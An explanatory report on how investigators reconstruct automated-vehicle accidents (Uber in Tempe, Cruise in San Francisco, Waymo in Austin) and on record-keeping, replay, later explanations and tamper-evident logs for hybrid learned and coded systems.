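On 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The main source is NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the accident report of the US National Transportation Safety Board. Investigators built a timeline from the car's data:

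| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Static |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Static |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between static and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Static |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Static, partly in the car's lane |
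| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The system never labelled her a pedestrian. Developers normally train such classifiers on data, so it is reasonable to attribute the wrong labels to the learned part of the system.

Under a rule that people had coded, the software stopped using an object's earlier positions to predict its path whenever the object's label changed. After most label changes, it therefore treated a woman walking steadily across the road as a new, stationary object. The design also did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

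Another coded response began 1.2 seconds before impact, when the system detected an emergency. Uber was worried about hard braking for false alarms, so the software suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. It did not alert the operator when this second began. After the delay, the software would brake as hard as its limits allowed only if this could still prevent the collision. Braking could no longer prevent it, so with 0.2 seconds left the system sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently. The car hit her at about 39 miles per hour.

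The recorded speeds allow a rough calculation of how these choices affected the impact speed. When the emergency began, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact. Immediate braking at the software's limit of 7 metres per second squared would have reduced the impact speed to about 17 miles per hour. But a second limit allowed braking to increase by only 5 metres per second squared each second, so the car would still have hit at 30 miles per hour or more. Removing the one-second delay alone would therefore have reduced the impact speed much less than removing both the delay and the second limit.

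Investigators could distinguish the labels the car assigned from its coded responses because the car had recorded each label, predicted path and planned action with a timestamp. They also needed Uber's account of the design. A video and a log of brake commands would have shown only that the car failed to brake.

An inward-facing camera showed that the operator looked down for about five of the last six seconds. The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was that she was distracted by her phone, and that Uber's inadequate safety procedures contributed. The forward-facing video was less reliable for judging what she could have seen, because investigators who visited the site at the same time of night found visibility considerably better than in the recording.

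### San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her in front of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, then moved forward again and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise commissioned a technical analysis from the engineering firm Exponent and released it as an attachment to a law firm's report on Cruise's dealings with regulators (Cruise, 2024).

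The car tracked the pedestrian correctly until the Nissan hit her, but then tracked her only intermittently. Its collision detection system used her tracked position just before the car hit her to work out which side of the car had made contact. Only her raised leg was in view of the relevant lidar sensors (laser scanners), so the position was wrong, and the system classified a frontal collision as a side collision.

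The software had a programmed response to each type of collision. A frontal collision here would have led to an emergency stop, but a side collision led to a stop in the outermost lane. Although the car was already in that lane, the map showed the lane's edge in the wrong place, so the software rejected the location and the car set off again about a twentieth of a second after stopping.

The dragging therefore had three causes: a wrong estimate, a coded response that moved the car, and an error in the map. With a correct map, the car would probably have stayed where it was despite the wrong estimate. Exponent describes the car's motion prediction as deep learning, but much of the perception section is blacked out in the published version, so outsiders can't tell how much of the tracking was learned.

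The car also had trouble labelling the pedestrian, but this didn't contribute to the second movement. After a collision, the software treated every object other than a motor vehicle or similar large object as a pedestrian, so only the pedestrian's position mattered. In Tempe, changing labels did great harm because the software discarded the object's history each time the label changed. An investigator can't judge how much an error in the learned part mattered without knowing the rule that used that part's output.

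Exponent reached these findings by reviewing the car's perception, prediction and planning data frame by frame, reading documents on the programmed collision responses, and interviewing Cruise's engineers. A fault log would have been little use, because Exponent found no hardware or software faults that could have contributed, and the car in Tempe had reported no failures either.

Even good records can leave room for dispute about whether an accident was avoidable. Exponent calculated that, to avoid the pedestrian completely, the car had to request braking at least 0.78 seconds before impact, about when she landed in its lane. It requested braking 0.25 seconds before impact. Exponent concluded that the collision may not have been avoidable, and that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, used the same figures to argue that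 the car had enough time to avoid her if it had responded at once. He also argued that it should not have moved again without approval from Cruise's remote staff, who connected when it was already pulling over.

Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles in November 2023. According to the recall notice, as quoted by NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, the collision detection system could make a car pull over when it should stay still.

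### A school bus in Austin, 2026

In a more recent case, a person supplied false information. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives preliminary findings on the incident, which involved a driverless Waymo car in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. According to Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026), the bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out, and the Waymo was the first vehicle to stop.

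The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026) reports that other vehicles passed a stopped school bus. A Waymo robotaxi queried a remote assistant about whether it was a school bus with active signals, the assistant said no, and the robotaxi drove past.

The question and answer show where the false fact entered. To learn why the assistant answered wrongly, investigators would also need the images on the assistant's screen and a record of any delay in sending them. They would need the software version too, because the Austin school district counted five incidents in November 2025 after an update meant to fix the problem. NTSB's *Automated Driving Systems Investigations* still listed the case as ongoing in June 2026.

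### Why replay can fail

An investigator can try to fill gaps in a record by *replay*, feeding the stored inputs back into the system and comparing the outputs, but this can fail.

Some models, including most language models, choose their output partly at random. Suppose a model wrongly classifies a contamination case as minor in 10% of runs. An investigator who reruns the case ten times has a 35% chance of never seeing the error. Storing the *seed*, the number that starts the random sequence, can make a run repeatable. But even with the same seed, different computers may round numbers differently, and a tiny change can move an estimate from 4.999 miles to 5.001 and cancel an alert that applies only within 5 miles.

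The software may have changed since the event, so the developer needs to keep every version of the network that was in service, along with the rules, the data and the programs that prepare the inputs.

A failed replay is hard to interpret when the record lacks intermediate values. Suppose the record contains only the radar tracks and the alert, and the replay produces no alert. The investigator can't tell whether the network's estimate or the rule changed. If the record also contains the network's estimate of 4.2 miles, the investigator can rerun the rule alone, which should give the same result every time. An advantage of hybrid systems is that this part of the decision remains repeatable even if the network is lost.

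A replay also has to start early enough. In Tempe, the predicted path depended on earlier labels, so replaying only the last second might have produced a different one.

A decision or accident is hardest to reconstruct when it involves a model that a supplier runs on its own computers. The supplier may update the model without changing its name, or withdraw the old version. A drug manufacturer that relies on such a model should store the complete text it sent and received, the settings, and any version number the supplier provides. These records show what happened, but they don't let an investigator test what the old model would have done with a different laboratory report. The manufacturer needs a contract that requires the supplier to keep the old version available for such tests.

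Even a perfect replay can't answer every "what if" question. If an investigator makes the car in the replay brake earlier, the recorded images no longer match the car's position. The investigator then has to simulate the rest of the sequence, which adds assumptions.

### Records and later explanations

Suppose an auditor asks a language model why it classified a contamination as minor in a decision six months ago. The model retains no record of that computation, so it generates a new answer from the question and whatever records the auditor supplies. That answer may sound convincing even if it is wrong. Reasoning that the model generated at the time is a better record, though it may not accurately describe how the model reached the classification.

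An explanation produced after the event can still be useful if someone can check it. An engineer who has the original network and its inputs can calculate a feature attribution months later, and another engineer can repeat the calculation. A language model can also help an investigator search a long log, if each statement in its summary cites a log entry. Whoever adds this material to the file should label it as later analysis, record its date and the model used, and keep it separate from the original record.

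Human accounts need similar care. The law firm that investigated Cruise noted that memories differ and fade. When accounts conflicted, it gave particular weight to documents from the time of the events.

### Protecting and opening the record

A company under investigation may have a motive to change its records. One protection is to give each entry a *hash*, a short code calculated from the entry and the previous entry's hash. If someone later changes an entry, its hash no longer matches, and neither do the hashes after it. The company could recalculate all these hashes, so an outside body should regularly receive a copy of the latest one. Hashes can't show that an entry was true when it was written or that the system recorded everything.

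Records of who looked at the evidence matter too. The lawyers could tell which Cruise employees had opened the incident database, but not whether those employees had viewed particular files, including photographs showing that the car had moved. The lawyers also couldn't determine conclusively which video Cruise had shown to California's Department of Motor Vehicles.

Storage limits how much a developer can keep. A car with nine cameras that each take ten one-megabyte images a second produces 324 gigabytes an hour. Recording intermediate values instead, at 200 bytes for each of 100 objects ten times a second, takes only 0.72 gigabytes an hour. A developer could keep these values for every trip and the images only around alerts and collisions. But a missed hazard triggers no alert, so the developer should also keep all images for a limited time in case someone reports a near miss.

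Investigators also need to find the right data quickly. Cruise's full video of the accident was available at 2:14 a.m., but staff didn't post it to the team handling the incident until 6:28. They were waiting for the car's entire video feed to download and didn't know they could get the accident footage earlier.

Privacy is a reason to limit these records, because they contain operators' voices, patients' data and pedestrians' faces. European data protection law generally forbids keeping personal data for longer than its purpose requires. Blurring faces protects people but changes the network's input, so a replay may give a different result. A developer could instead keep the originals encrypted and release them only for an investigation.

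Operators may also fear that their employer will use recordings against them. EASA limits the third use of EXP-09 to official safety investigations, which aim to prevent accidents rather than assign responsibility. US law similarly bars using an NTSB accident report in a civil suit for damages from that accident.

Trade secrets can prevent outsiders from checking an investigation. Cruise said the public version of Exponent's analysis omitted confidential business information. It redacts tables in the section on collision responses, so readers can learn that a side collision led to a pull-over but can't check the full set of rules. Exponent relied on data from Cruise and could not guarantee that they were accurate or complete. A regulator can reduce these problems by reading the unredacted version in confidence and collecting the data directly from the vehicle.

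The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with Automated Driving Systems* (2024) found that companies' reports on crashes and *disengagements*, when automated driving stops, vary substantially in detail, and it proposed a common template. In March 2026, after investigating two fatal crashes involving Ford's BlueCruise driver assistance system, the NTSB called for requirements on crash data recording. For a hybrid system, such requirements would help most if they covered the values passed between its parts as well as speed, steering and braking.
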